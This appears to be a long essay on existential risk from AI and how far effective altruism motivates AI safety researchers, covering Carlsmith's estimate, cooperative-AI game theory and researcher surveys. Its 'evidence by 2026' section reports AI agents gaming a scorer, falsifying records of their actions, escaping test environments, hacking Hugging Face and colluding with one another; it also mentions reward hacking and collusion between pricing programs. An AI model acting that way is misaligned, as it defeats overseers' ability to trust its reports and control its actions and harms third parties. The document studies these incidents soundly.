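Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises yields about 5 per cent. He didn't put much weight on the exact figure, since his low and high guesses for the premises gave a range from 1 to 40 per cent, and by May 2022 he had raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Someone who now takes it for granted that companies can build these systems and want to would get about 10 per cent from his other four numbers.

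The premise about difficulty matters most for researchers, because it is the one their work could make false. It compares the difficulty of building a safe system with that of building one that merely looks good enough to use. A company would not release a system it knew would seize power, but it might release one that seemed fine and was very profitable, especially if a competitor was about to release its own. If researchers found an easy way to tell the two apart, or to train the dangerous tendency out, most of the rest of the argument would lose its force.

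The method is also disputed. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reviewer of the report objected that splitting the risk into steps that must all occur makes it look smaller than it is. The reviewer preferred to ask what would have to go right for catastrophe to become very unlikely. Carlsmith restated his argument in that positive form and still got 5 per cent, though he admitted that he had made his numbers consistent.

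A bias in the other direction is just as plausible. Carlsmith pointed out that most people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, and that his choice of job made him one of them. When he posted *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the EA Forum, he described the views as his own rather than Open Philanthropy's. An early commenter thought the report's 5 per cent estimate was too low. However, the argument uses no EA premise about value until perhaps the final step, and most people would mind permanently losing control of the world whatever they thought about doing the most good.

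### The evidence by 2026

For a long time, researchers had little evidence with which to test these ideas. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found many cases in which AI systems had exploited loopholes in the goals their designers set. In one, OpenAI rewarded a program for hitting targets in a boat-racing game, and the program drove its boat in circles, crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. But Hadshar knew of no public example of a misaligned system seeking power, and judged the evidence "concerning but inconclusive".

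She also interviewed six researchers who worked on existential risk from AI, and several told her that experimental evidence was only a small part of why they worried. They could still be right, but people who reached a conclusion by argument may be quick to read an ambiguous experiment as confirming it. Some critics compare research on AI scheming with the ape-language studies of the 1970s for this reason.

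The evidence grew stronger in May 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published a report on 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that agents escaped from test environments, fabricated results and tried to hide what they had done.

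Two months later, agents OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had set them cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them.

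Nobody had asked the agents to enter another company's computers or form alliances, but they did both because it helped them towards a score. This is good evidence that power is useful to systems with almost any goal. Carlsmith's list of what power-seeking might look like, written five years earlier, included hacking, escaping from confinement and coordinating illicitly with other AI systems.

The evidence for a treacherous turn is weaker. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their actions, and more than 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained false entries. These were small trials and easy to notice, and the agents meant to fool the scorer. Greenblatt (2026), a shorter account with the same title, reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Even so, people would have relied on the same records to find out what had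 happened.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who had earlier forecast the arrival of transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, thought the incident was "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating known six months before. But she thought the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to play a long game. Her figure is a judgement of how far the behaviour had moved, and nobody knows whether the remaining distance is as easy to cover.

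A commenter on Cotra's post suggested, more simply, that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that hiding information helped. This is probably right about much of what happened, but it isn't reassuring, because Bostrom's argument doesn't require malice. It does matter whether an agent's aims outlast its task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is odd for a system that aims only to raise its own score. But some of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they may have had little to lose.

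The incident also bears on Carlsmith's hope that people will respond to warnings. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), OpenAI said it had slowed some of its research and strengthened its security and monitoring. Cotra fears that later systems will hide better and that we may not get another warning this clear. The investigators' experience gives this fear some support. They had six days at OpenAI and far too many records to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have caught any.

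### When well-behaved systems harm each other

The danger discussed so far comes from a system whose aims conflict with ours. Some researchers also worry that AI systems acting for different people might come into conflict with each other, even if every developer aligned its systems almost perfectly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 per cent very quickly, and automated high-speed traders played a major role.

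*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) shows how bad this could get with a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, a game that the economist Kaushik Basu introduced in 1994. Two AI agents jointly provide a service, and each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. The quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers. Both we and the agents want it to be as high as possible, but the agent that chooses the lower number also gets a bonus of 4. If they choose the same number, each gets half the bonus.

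If both choose 7, the service has quality 7 and each agent gets 7 + 2 = 9. But if one agent chooses 6 instead, the quality falls to 6 and that agent gets the whole bonus, for a total of 10, while the other gets 6. The other agent then has a reason to go lower too. In general, if both choose *n*, each gets *n* + 2, and an agent that drops to *n* − 1 gets (*n* − 1) + 4 = *n* + 3, which is always one more. So each agent has a reason to undercut the other until both choose 0, where neither can go lower and an agent that moved up would lose its share of the bonus.

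Both agents choosing 0 is therefore the only equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither agent would gain by changing its choice alone. Each agent gets 2 instead of 9, and we get a service of quality 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld write that typical learning algorithms would also reach this outcome if each optimized only its own agent's payoff.

Neither agent wanted a bad service. Each agent's payoff never differs from the quality of the service by more than 4, and we can make that gap look as small as we like by lengthening the scale. If the agents can choose any whole number from 0 to 1,000 and the bonus stays at 4, each agent's payoff is within 0.4 per cent of the scale of what we want. That sounds like excellent alignment, but undercutting by one still gains a point, so the agents still go down to 0, and this time we lose 1,000.

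Each agent compares its options one step at a time. Going one step lower loses it 1 in quality and gains it 2 in bonus, however high the scale goes. If the bonus were less than 2, undercutting wouldn't benefit either agent, and both could settle on the highest quality. So aligning each agent a little better can fix the problem, but only if the remaining misalignment is small compared with a single step. If the agents could lower their quality by tiny amounts, even a tiny bonus would ruin the outcome.

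One way out is for agents to meet repeatedly, so that they can punish each other for cheating. Conitzer and Oesterheld illustrate this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two agents get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Cheating gains an agent 1 now but loses it 2 in every later round, so it isn't worthwhile if each agent gives the next round at least a third as much weight as the current one. Repetition can't help with something that happens only once, such as a nuclear war.

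Unlike people, two programs could read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. In one design, a program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright and the others copy it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defected against this design would do worse, averaging about 1.03 instead of the 3 it would get by cooperating.

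We don't always want AI systems to cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld mention pricing programs that might collude against customers, and safety methods that depend on AI systems competing with each other. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated very well. A researcher who made AI agents better at trusting one another, without making them care more about people, could have made that incident worse.

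### From a foundation to a university laboratory

Research on conflict between AI systems shows how an EA concern reaches universities. In 2020 the Effective Altruism Foundation, a European organisation, published a research agenda by Jesse Clifton on conflict and cooperation between advanced AI systems. The foundation's main priority was preventing extreme suffering on a vast scale. This differs from maximising the number of future people, and someone who sees no value in creating extra lives can share it. It is a reason to study conflict because powerful AI systems might threaten to do terrible things to get their way, and might sometimes carry out the threats.

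The Center for Emerging Risk Research, a grantmaker with similar interests, had money to spend on the problem. It later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures. According to the EA Forum, it gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, and earlier grants went to the Center on Long-Term Risk, which took over the Effective Altruism Foundation's work on AI conflict. It also invested early in the AI company Anthropic.

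Its $15 million commitment created the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on helping advanced AI systems to cooperate for everyone's benefit. The charity chooses what to support by importance, neglectedness and tractability, the criteria effective altruists use to compare causes. It explains that these differ from ordinary academic standards. The charity sees less reason to pay for work that somebody will do anyway, even if several research groups are racing to solve the problem and everyone in the field admires it. It leaves some room for curiosity and luck. It says it favours work that improves cooperation more than it improves skills such as deception, which is a sensible response to the danger of AI systems cooperating against us.

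Macroscopic and the Cooperative AI Foundation have both supported the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab, which Vincent Conitzer runs at Carnegie Mellon University. Conitzer advises the foundation, and one of its trustees is Clifton, who now makes grants for Macroscopic. The paper that includes the Traveler's Dilemma cites Clifton's agenda as related work.

This funding path doesn't necessarily explain the research. Before the foundation existed, Conitzer had published work on how people in a social network can sustain cooperation and on how opponents might disarm in stages. As a game theorist, he was interested in cooperation before there was EA money for it, whatever his reasons for accepting the money later. The money has probably let his laboratory do more of this work and concentrate more on advanced AI, but how much more is unknown because nobody can observe what he would have done without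 it.

Most of the research doesn't depend on EA premises. Anyone can check the Traveler's Dilemma by hand, and views about future generations don't affect the answer. The research also matters for ordinary reasons, since AI systems already trade shares and set prices, and may soon interact on roads and in power grids.

EA premises matter more to the choice of questions. Conitzer and Oesterheld want a game theory for highly advanced AI agents, and some of their work is on what an agent should do when it faces a copy of itself. Someone concerned mainly with today's markets would probably put collusion between pricing programs first, but the belief that conflict between future systems could cause suffering on an enormous scale is a reason to start on the stranger questions now. A computer scientist who rejects that reason for doing the work early might still find the questions interesting, because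 people copy software all the time.

Other funders have become interested too. In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm, announced a $10 million fund for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents. A company whose agents will have to deal with everyone else's has reason to fund this research even if it has no interest in effective altruism. If such funders keep coming, the subject will become less neglected, and the foundation will have less reason, by its own criteria, to pay for the work.

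## What counts as being motivated by effective altruism

Conitzer's laboratory receives money from funders linked to effective altruism, yet he explained his research without mentioning the movement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building AI that poses large-scale risks to humanity, asks researchers who join its network why they care about "AI existential safety". Conitzer answered that AI systems will increasingly deal with each other directly, with little chance for people to step in. If each stubbornly pursues its own objectives, they may all end up far worse off than if they had cooperated. He gave the Traveler's Dilemma as an example.

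Two people can agree on every fact about Conitzer and still disagree about whether EA motivates him if one is judging by the money and the other by the statement.

### Five connections to effective altruism

Some academics openly identify with the movement. Michael Noetel, an associate professor at the University of Queensland, begins his statement for the Future of Life Institute by saying that he chairs Effective Altruism Australia.

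Others agree with the reasoning behind effective altruism but don't call themselves effective altruists. In *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one participant agrees with many of EA's core principles but has decided never to publicly identify as an effective altruist. The participant fears that people would picture someone who reads a lot of blog posts and works in tech, rather than someone with a view about how to allocate charitable resources.

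A researcher may also have come to AI safety through EA's books, courses or student groups, whatever she thinks of the movement now. Another participant in the same discussion identified as an effective altruist for a few years and drew a lot of inspiration from the movement, but would now prefer the term "post-EA" if it existed.

Accepting a grant does not commit the recipient to the donor's moral philosophy. For example, the early donors to LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, include Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute, and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that funds research in many fields.

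Finally, people can conclude that AI safety deserves their time without relying on EA's premises. In his statement, Stuart Russell argues that intelligence gives us power over the world and other species, that we will eventually build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that we'll therefore have to keep power, forever, over things far more powerful than we are. He doesn't compare the problem with malaria or appeal to the number of future people.

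Of these connections, only accepting EA's reasoning is itself a motive. A researcher calling herself an effective altruist is evidence that she accepts the reasoning, entering the field through the EA community is part of her history, and a grant pays for work she may have wanted to do anyway.

### Reasons and causes

Suppose a woman reads in her church newsletter that a factory is polluting the river where she fishes, and she campaigns against the factory. She might never have heard about the pollution without the church, but she is campaigning because she fishes there.

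Bengio's account of his change of mind shows that a researcher can understand an argument about AI risk without acting on it. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he writes that his research had been purely scientific for most of a career that began in 1986. Around 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which argues that we may lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but carried on as before because he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

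Then OpenAI released ChatGPT. He looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody knew how to make a powerful AI agent controllable. He also often thought about his 20-month-old grandson. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he said that "love, not fear" had made him change course.

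In his essay, Bengio says that Russell's book made him consider the question, ChatGPT convinced him that it was urgent, and his family gave him the reason to act. He does not mention EA. He warns that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking, and people often remember their reasons for changing their minds as simpler than they were. But he published the essay in the year he changed his mind, so it is better evidence than most such accounts.

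EA may still have been an indirect cause. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), EA has heavily influenced the field's trajectory. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher, went further, telling AFP at an EA conference that without the movement's pioneers "nobody would still today take this issue very seriously" (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, Khaleej Times, 2026). That is surely too strong, since a chatbot did more than any EA pioneer to make Bengio take it seriously. But when Bengio then read about AI safety, he had more to read because EA donors had been funding the work.

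We can therefore infer little about any one researcher from a claim about the field. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which *Mind the Gap!* credits with turning Nick Bostrom's and Eliezer Yudkowsky's philosophical worries into a technical agenda. In a statement for the Future of Life Institute, Steinhardt says that AI may come to do almost all human work, and that a good outcome will need better forecasts, better tools and more prepared people, starting from basic research. He once worked for Open Philanthropy, according to his biography in Schmidt Sciences' *Jacob Steinhardt*. That job may be relevant, but it doesn't show whether he shares the organization's philosophy.

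### A test with two questions

To find out how much EA motivates a researcher, we can ask whether she would work on AI safety if EA had never existed, and whether she would stop if she came to reject its premises.

| Would she work on it if EA had never existed? | Would she stop if she rejected EA's premises? | What EA explains |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | How she found the problem and why she works on it |
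| No | No | How she found it, but she has other reasons to continue |
| Yes | Yes | Little, although she reasons as effective altruists do |
| Yes | No | Neither |

People used the reasoning in the third row before the effective altruism movement existed. Yudkowsky's institute, for example, used it in its 2002 appeal to donors.

Lucy Farnik, a researcher at the University of Bristol, seems to belong in the first row. In her statement for the Future of Life Institute, she writes that she has always wanted to do as much good as she can and had planned on earning to give. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, helped change her career completely. Without the movement, she would probably be doing something else.

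The second question is harder to answer, even for her. She also thinks AI is by far the most likely way for humanity to go extinct in the near future. She would still think so if she stopped believing that she should do as much good as possible, and that view of AI would give almost anyone a reason to work on the problem. Her wish to do good may also have come before EA, in which case the movement showed her how to act on it.

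Noetel's case shows how the test can fail. He gives reasons that any effective altruist would recognise: AI is the most likely existential risk of the coming century, the problem is neglected, and he has useful skills. He adds that he has children, and thinks there's a realistic chance that they won't live long, flourishing lives because humanity loses control of AI. Suppose either motive would be enough on its own. If he gave up EA's premises, he would carry on for his children, and if he had no children, he would still carry on for EA's reasons, so the test implies that neither motivates him.

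Asking instead whether each motive would have been enough alone gives the right answer about Noetel, but not about people whose motives are weaker. A doctoral student might choose a thesis on AI safety because she finds the topic interesting, thinks it does a lot of good by EA's standards, and expects it to help her career. If each motive is worth 3 points to her and the best other topic is worth 5, then EA accounts for a third of the topic's appeal. Yet none of the three motives would have been enough alone, since 3 is less than 5, and none was necessary, since the other two would still add up to 6.

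If the other topic had been worth 7 points, losing any one motive would have changed her choice, and each would count as decisive under the original test. Her motives are the same in both cases, so the test result depends partly on what else she could have done.

It is also unclear what a world without effective altruism would lack. If it lacked only the movement and its money, Bostrom's papers and Yudkowsky's blog posts would still exist, and a student might still have found them. If it also lacked the question of how to do the most good, it would be so different from ours that nobody could say what its computer scientists would study.

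The second question must also specify a point in the researcher's career. Someone who stops believing in EA after ten years in AI safety has colleagues, skills and perhaps a professorship in the field. She may stay because she is now good at the work, so her staying doesn't show that EA was unimportant when she chose it.

### What researchers say about their reasons

More than sixty faculty members belong to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community*. Professors can apply to join if they want funding for graduate students or postdocs who work on existential safety. This gives them an incentive to sound worried about extinction, but no particular reason to mention how they first heard of the problem. A short answer that omits EA is therefore only weak evidence that EA played no part.

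Some of the answers sound like EA without using the name. Olle Häggström, a professor at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, writes in his statement that contributing to a solution is "the best I can do" to help ensure a blissful future for humanity. An effective altruist might say the same, but Häggström is comparing ways to secure humanity's future, while effective altruists also ask whether that is a better goal than, say, curing malaria. Many people want to be as useful as possible to a cause they chose for other reasons.

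David Krueger's statement describes the problem as an "ethical priority". Most academics in the field became worried about AI after they had started studying it, but Krueger says he got into AI because he was worried about its effects on society, and existential risk in particular. CIFAR's *David Krueger*, a profile from the Canadian research organisation that supports his post in Montreal, gives his aim as reducing the risk of human extinction. He therefore very likely has a moral motive. It could be EA's, but it could also be the ordinary belief that one ought to help prevent a disaster, and he doesn't say who first persuaded him that there might be one.

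Scientific curiosity motivates some of the work. Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, says that some of her questions about AI and the human condition kept her awake as a child. Researchers also need a problem they can make progress on. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, had known about the alignment community since around 2006 but kept it "at arm's length". He explained why in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, which he gave to a student EA club just after FTX collapsed in November 2022. He thought that a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics, and alignment had neither. Without them, he feared, people would work on whatever the influential leaders thought important. He changed his mind because systems such as GPT-3 let researchers try out safety measures and see whether they worked. He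 took a year's leave to do this at OpenAI.

Aaronson reminded the students that, as effective altruists, they knew a problem must be tractable as well as big. That remark isn't enough to count him as an effective altruist, since scientists were avoiding hopeless problems long before EA made tractability a criterion.

Bengio did nearly the opposite. He told Fortune (2026) that when he first took the danger seriously, he felt "desperate" and did not know how to fix it. Someone ranking problems by tractability would have ranked this one low. He also told Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really, really badly wrong was unacceptable to him. An effective altruist would normally ask how much it costs to lower that 1 per cent, and whether the money would save more lives elsewhere. Bengio's reasoning is closer to the precautionary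 principle, which he invokes in his talk, and to the reasoning of a grandfather. EA's impartiality gives his grandson no special weight, though Bengio is also concerned for the "multitudes" whose lives are at risk.

He also felt responsible for what he had helped to build. His essay describes the pain of asking whether his life's work might be dangerous. That kind of responsibility matters little in effective altruism, which would give a stranger with the same skills just as much reason to help. Samuel Bowman expresses a less personal, professional concern in a statement he wrote as a professor at New York University. He expects people to use AI in increasingly high-stakes settings even if nobody has shown that it is robust, and he fears catastrophic accidents. An engineer might worry about a new type of bridge in the same way.

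Concern about present harms is another motive. Jared Moore, of Stanford University, hopes that safety work will reduce both the risk from rogue agents and the "everyday havoc" from systems we don't understand. Someone who cared only about present harms could do much of the same research.

Few people will tell a funder that they chose a subject to advance their career. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. She and Sarah Wiegreffe had already explained the popularity of one branch of safety research, mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." If EA donors fund these incentives, the movement has influenced the students who respond to them, but those students don't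 necessarily share its reasons.

### Effective altruist, or only adjacent

Many people with some tie to EA describe themselves as "EA-adjacent", meaning they are close to the movement but don't count themselves as members. Isabel Dahlgren writes in *On my relation to effective altruism* that she began to think of herself this way when she read Peter Singer's *The Life You Can Save* in high school. The term also covers people who have worked in EA organisations for years. It is common enough that the EA Forum once renamed itself the EA-Adjacent Forum for April Fools' Day (*It's the EA-Adjacent Forum now*).

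Embarrassment may explain why the term "EA-adjacent" spread after FTX collapsed, but one participant in *EA Adjacency as FTX trauma* recalls that many people in Britain who worked on EA causes already declined the EA label before 2020. There are also principled reasons to decline it. People who treat EA as a question may think it makes no sense as an identity. A participant in *What are your main reservations about identifying as an effective altruist?* finds it hard to know whether they are altruistic, and harder still to know whether their altruism is effective. *The term EA aligned carries baggage* adds that people may take "EA aligned" to require longtermism, donating a fixed share of one's income or giving up meat.

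Others understate a real tie to effective altruism for various reasons. One participant in the FTX discussion compares an effective altruist to a liberal Episcopalian who, when talking to someone who has met only Mormons, finds it easier not to say "Christian" than to explain the difference. Another points out that people discount a New York Yankees fan's prediction that the team will win the World Series. Scientists have even more to lose from seeming partisan, because their results are of little use if nobody trusts their judgement. Some feel that the movement's leaders let them down, and by late 2026 there were political reasons as well.

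People don't always know which of these reasons is theirs. One participant suspects that EA's low status in some circles may be the main reason, even when people tell themselves they are trying to win others over to AI safety or protect their careers.

There is less testimony about people who overstate effective altruism's influence on their research, but some have an incentive to. An applicant to an EA-linked funder has reason to describe her project in terms of scale, neglectedness and tractability, even if she chose it because she found the mathematics beautiful. Someone who loves the community may credit it with a decision she was already close to making.

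Outsiders can overstate a researcher's connection to effective altruism. For *Doom Inc*, an article about a well-funded movement that wants people to fear AI, The Logic asked Bengio about his part in open letters on AI risk. He replied that the work was essential to protect democracy and humanity, and that he wasn't affiliated with the Future of Life Institute. The institute later donated to LawZero, Bengio's nonprofit, but that doesn't make his denial untrue.

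## What surveys show about researchers' motives

No published study appears to have asked a representative sample of academics whether effective altruism motivates them to work on AI safety. Researchers have instead surveyed AI scientists about their worries and members of the EA community about which causes they favour, and have searched safety papers for their stated aims. Yoshua Bengio's essay and Lucy Farnik's statement each describe one person's motives, so they do not show how common those motives are.

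### The one thing that worries them most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, report what they believe is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. In the summer of 2024, the University College London team emailed 99,516 people who had recently written AI papers, picked at random from an online repository, and analysed 4,260 replies. Most respondents (77 per cent) worked at universities or research organisations. The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered it, 3.4 per cent named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or lost jobs (7.1).

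Ananya Karanam, who sorted these answers by hand, reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent was much the same in universities and companies, and that a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. The team put "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0) and "disempowerment" (1.0) in separate categories. One answer could go into as many as three categories, so the shares may overlap. Between 4 and 10.4 per cent of the answers therefore fell into at least one of these three categories or the original 3 per cent.

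This question measures a worry, and people can have the worry without EA's reasons for it, as Stuart Russell does. But it does give a rough ceiling. Anyone whom the argument from doing the most good had persuaded to put AI first would probably name something in those four categories, so the argument has probably persuaded at most about a tenth of AI researchers. (The ceiling is rough because an effective altruist might fear engineered pandemics most, and write "misuse".)

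Researchers' concerns seem to depend a good deal on what they expect of the technology. About half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks, was inevitable. Of that group, 5 per cent worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who thought it wasn't inevitable. Bengio fits this pattern, since Russell's argument didn't change his work until ChatGPT led him to expect such AI sooner.

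People give different answers when they can choose from a list. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each picked the three risks, out of 24, that most concerned them for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, picked by 26.8 per cent, and 21.6 per cent picked dangerous capabilities in AI systems. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, about half the share that these two received. The question also left out concerns about catastrophes after 2030.

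### Why AI Impacts' numbers look so different

In January 2024, headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from AI Impacts, a research group whose lead researcher, Katja Grace, ran the same survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the 2023 results, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method.

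| | AI Impacts, 2023 | O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom they invited | About 20,000 authors from five conferences and a journal | 99,516 authors from an online repository |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Share who began to answer | 15% | 7.6% |
| Replies analysed | 2,778 (14% of invitations) | 4,260 (4% of invitations) |
| Question | Probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | The one thing that most worries you |
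| Result | Median of 5%, or 10% in one version | 3.4% named existential risk |

Grace criticises the London team for a response rate of 4 per cent, although the team reports 7.6 per cent. Both figures are correct, because the higher one counts everyone who began the survey and the lower one counts only the replies the team used. AI Impacts had a higher response rate by either measure.

The results are consistent because 5 per cent is a probability and 3.4 per cent is a share of people. A researcher can think extinction is unlikely, worry more about fake news, and answer both surveys honestly.

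Still, the two answers sit oddly together for anyone who thinks like an effective altruist. A 5 per cent chance that AI kills everybody would mean 400 million expected deaths, which ought to put it far above misinformation. So if the typical researcher gives 5 per cent and worries most about something else, either she doesn't rank her worries by how much is at stake, or she doesn't quite mean 5 per cent. (She may also have been thinking of disempowerment, which needn't kill anyone. Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5 per cent is literal extinction.)

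There is some evidence that people don't mean the extinction probabilities they give in surveys. In a 2023 study that Grace discusses, one group first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that someone who had a minuscule chance in mind would write 0 or 1 per cent, not 5, and that she knows of no other study with this result. Her reply is reasonable, but her own survey has a similar problem. AI Impacts gave different versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups, and the 10 per cent came from the group asked how likely it was that people would lose control of AI and that this would cause extinction. Losing control is only one way AI might cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than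 extinction from AI by any route.

In the same survey, 54.7 per cent said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research. Many researchers evidently won't rule out a catastrophe but think the public misunderstands it. The 5 per cent figure is good evidence that they don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't reliably show how big they think it is.

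### The dispute over framing and funding

Several scientists thought that AI Impacts had produced the alarming result by its choice of questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that some of them asked people to assume that machines will eventually outdo humans at every task. He's right about those, but AI Impacts also asked about extinction without that assumption, and the median was again 5 per cent. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would cause extinction.

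Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had drawn its respondents from the leading machine-learning conferences but not from those on AI ethics, where people who study discrimination and privacy publish. That choice determines whose opinions are counted as those of AI researchers.

Worried people may also have been more willing to reply. Grace's best evidence against this is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5 per cent. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the last page.

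Some people may have declined because they disapproved, as Dietterich did. Based on a tiny informal poll, Grace suggests that this might explain 10 per cent of the refusals, or 8.5 per cent of everyone invited, since 85 per cent didn't reply. Even if all of these people would have answered below 5 per cent, the share of researchers who give 5 per cent or more would fall only from a half to about 46 per cent.

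The concern about funding is harder to dismiss, because Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds have both given money to AI Impacts. Scientific American reports that some researchers blame the movement for the focus on extinction. Grace says that she has written one of the best pieces against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than outsiders think. She also sees little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. This is a decent answer to the charge that she slanted the results. But a critic could reply that the money was easy to find because the funders already cared about extinction. In that case, the funders would have influenced what the survey asked its 2,778 respondents, regardless of the answers.

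O'Donovan's London team also had a view, presenting its 3 per cent figure as a corrective to AI safety's emphasis on speculative risks. A question about a single greatest worry suits that purpose as well as a question about extinction suits Grace's.

EA money went to the people who ran the surveys in this dispute. Neither team asked respondents whether they had EA grants, knew anyone in the movement or accepted its reasoning. Respondents' fears about AI do not show whether they were influenced by EA either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 poll in which 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters, hardly any of whom can have been effective altruists, agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

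### Safety researchers and their colleagues

The large surveys don't separate safety researchers from everyone else in AI, but *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) does. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 replies. About two-thirds came from academics, 16 per cent from industry and 9 per cent from safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had been through the same Cambridge fellowship as Field.

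They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 |
| Human-level AI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 |

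Of these statements, the groups differ least on self-preservation, which is central to Nick Bostrom's argument, and most on whether catastrophic risks are overstated.

The safety researchers' averages almost certainly come from only seven people, though, because each is a whole number divided by 7 (1.57 is 11 divided by 7, and 4.71 is 33 divided by 7). Seven fellows from one programme can't represent a whole field.

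The answers of the whole sample are more useful. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention, but the overlap shows that one can infer little about a researcher from a single such answer.

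Field also asked about terms such as "instrumental convergence", the standard name for the claim that survival and power are useful for almost any goal. Of the academics, 70 per cent had at most heard of it. The least concerned were the least familiar with such terms, which Field takes as a reason to teach the concepts better. It could equally be that people read about these concepts because they are already worried.

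Knowing the term does suggest that a researcher has met the literature of Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, so this is a faint trace of how she came to the subject. (Open Philanthropy looked into what drew people in more directly in 2020, but, as Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, explains, it surveyed only people doing or interested in longtermist work.)

In 2024, AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed a larger group of safety researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. AE Studio recruited them through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum and promised a $40 donation for each eligible reply.

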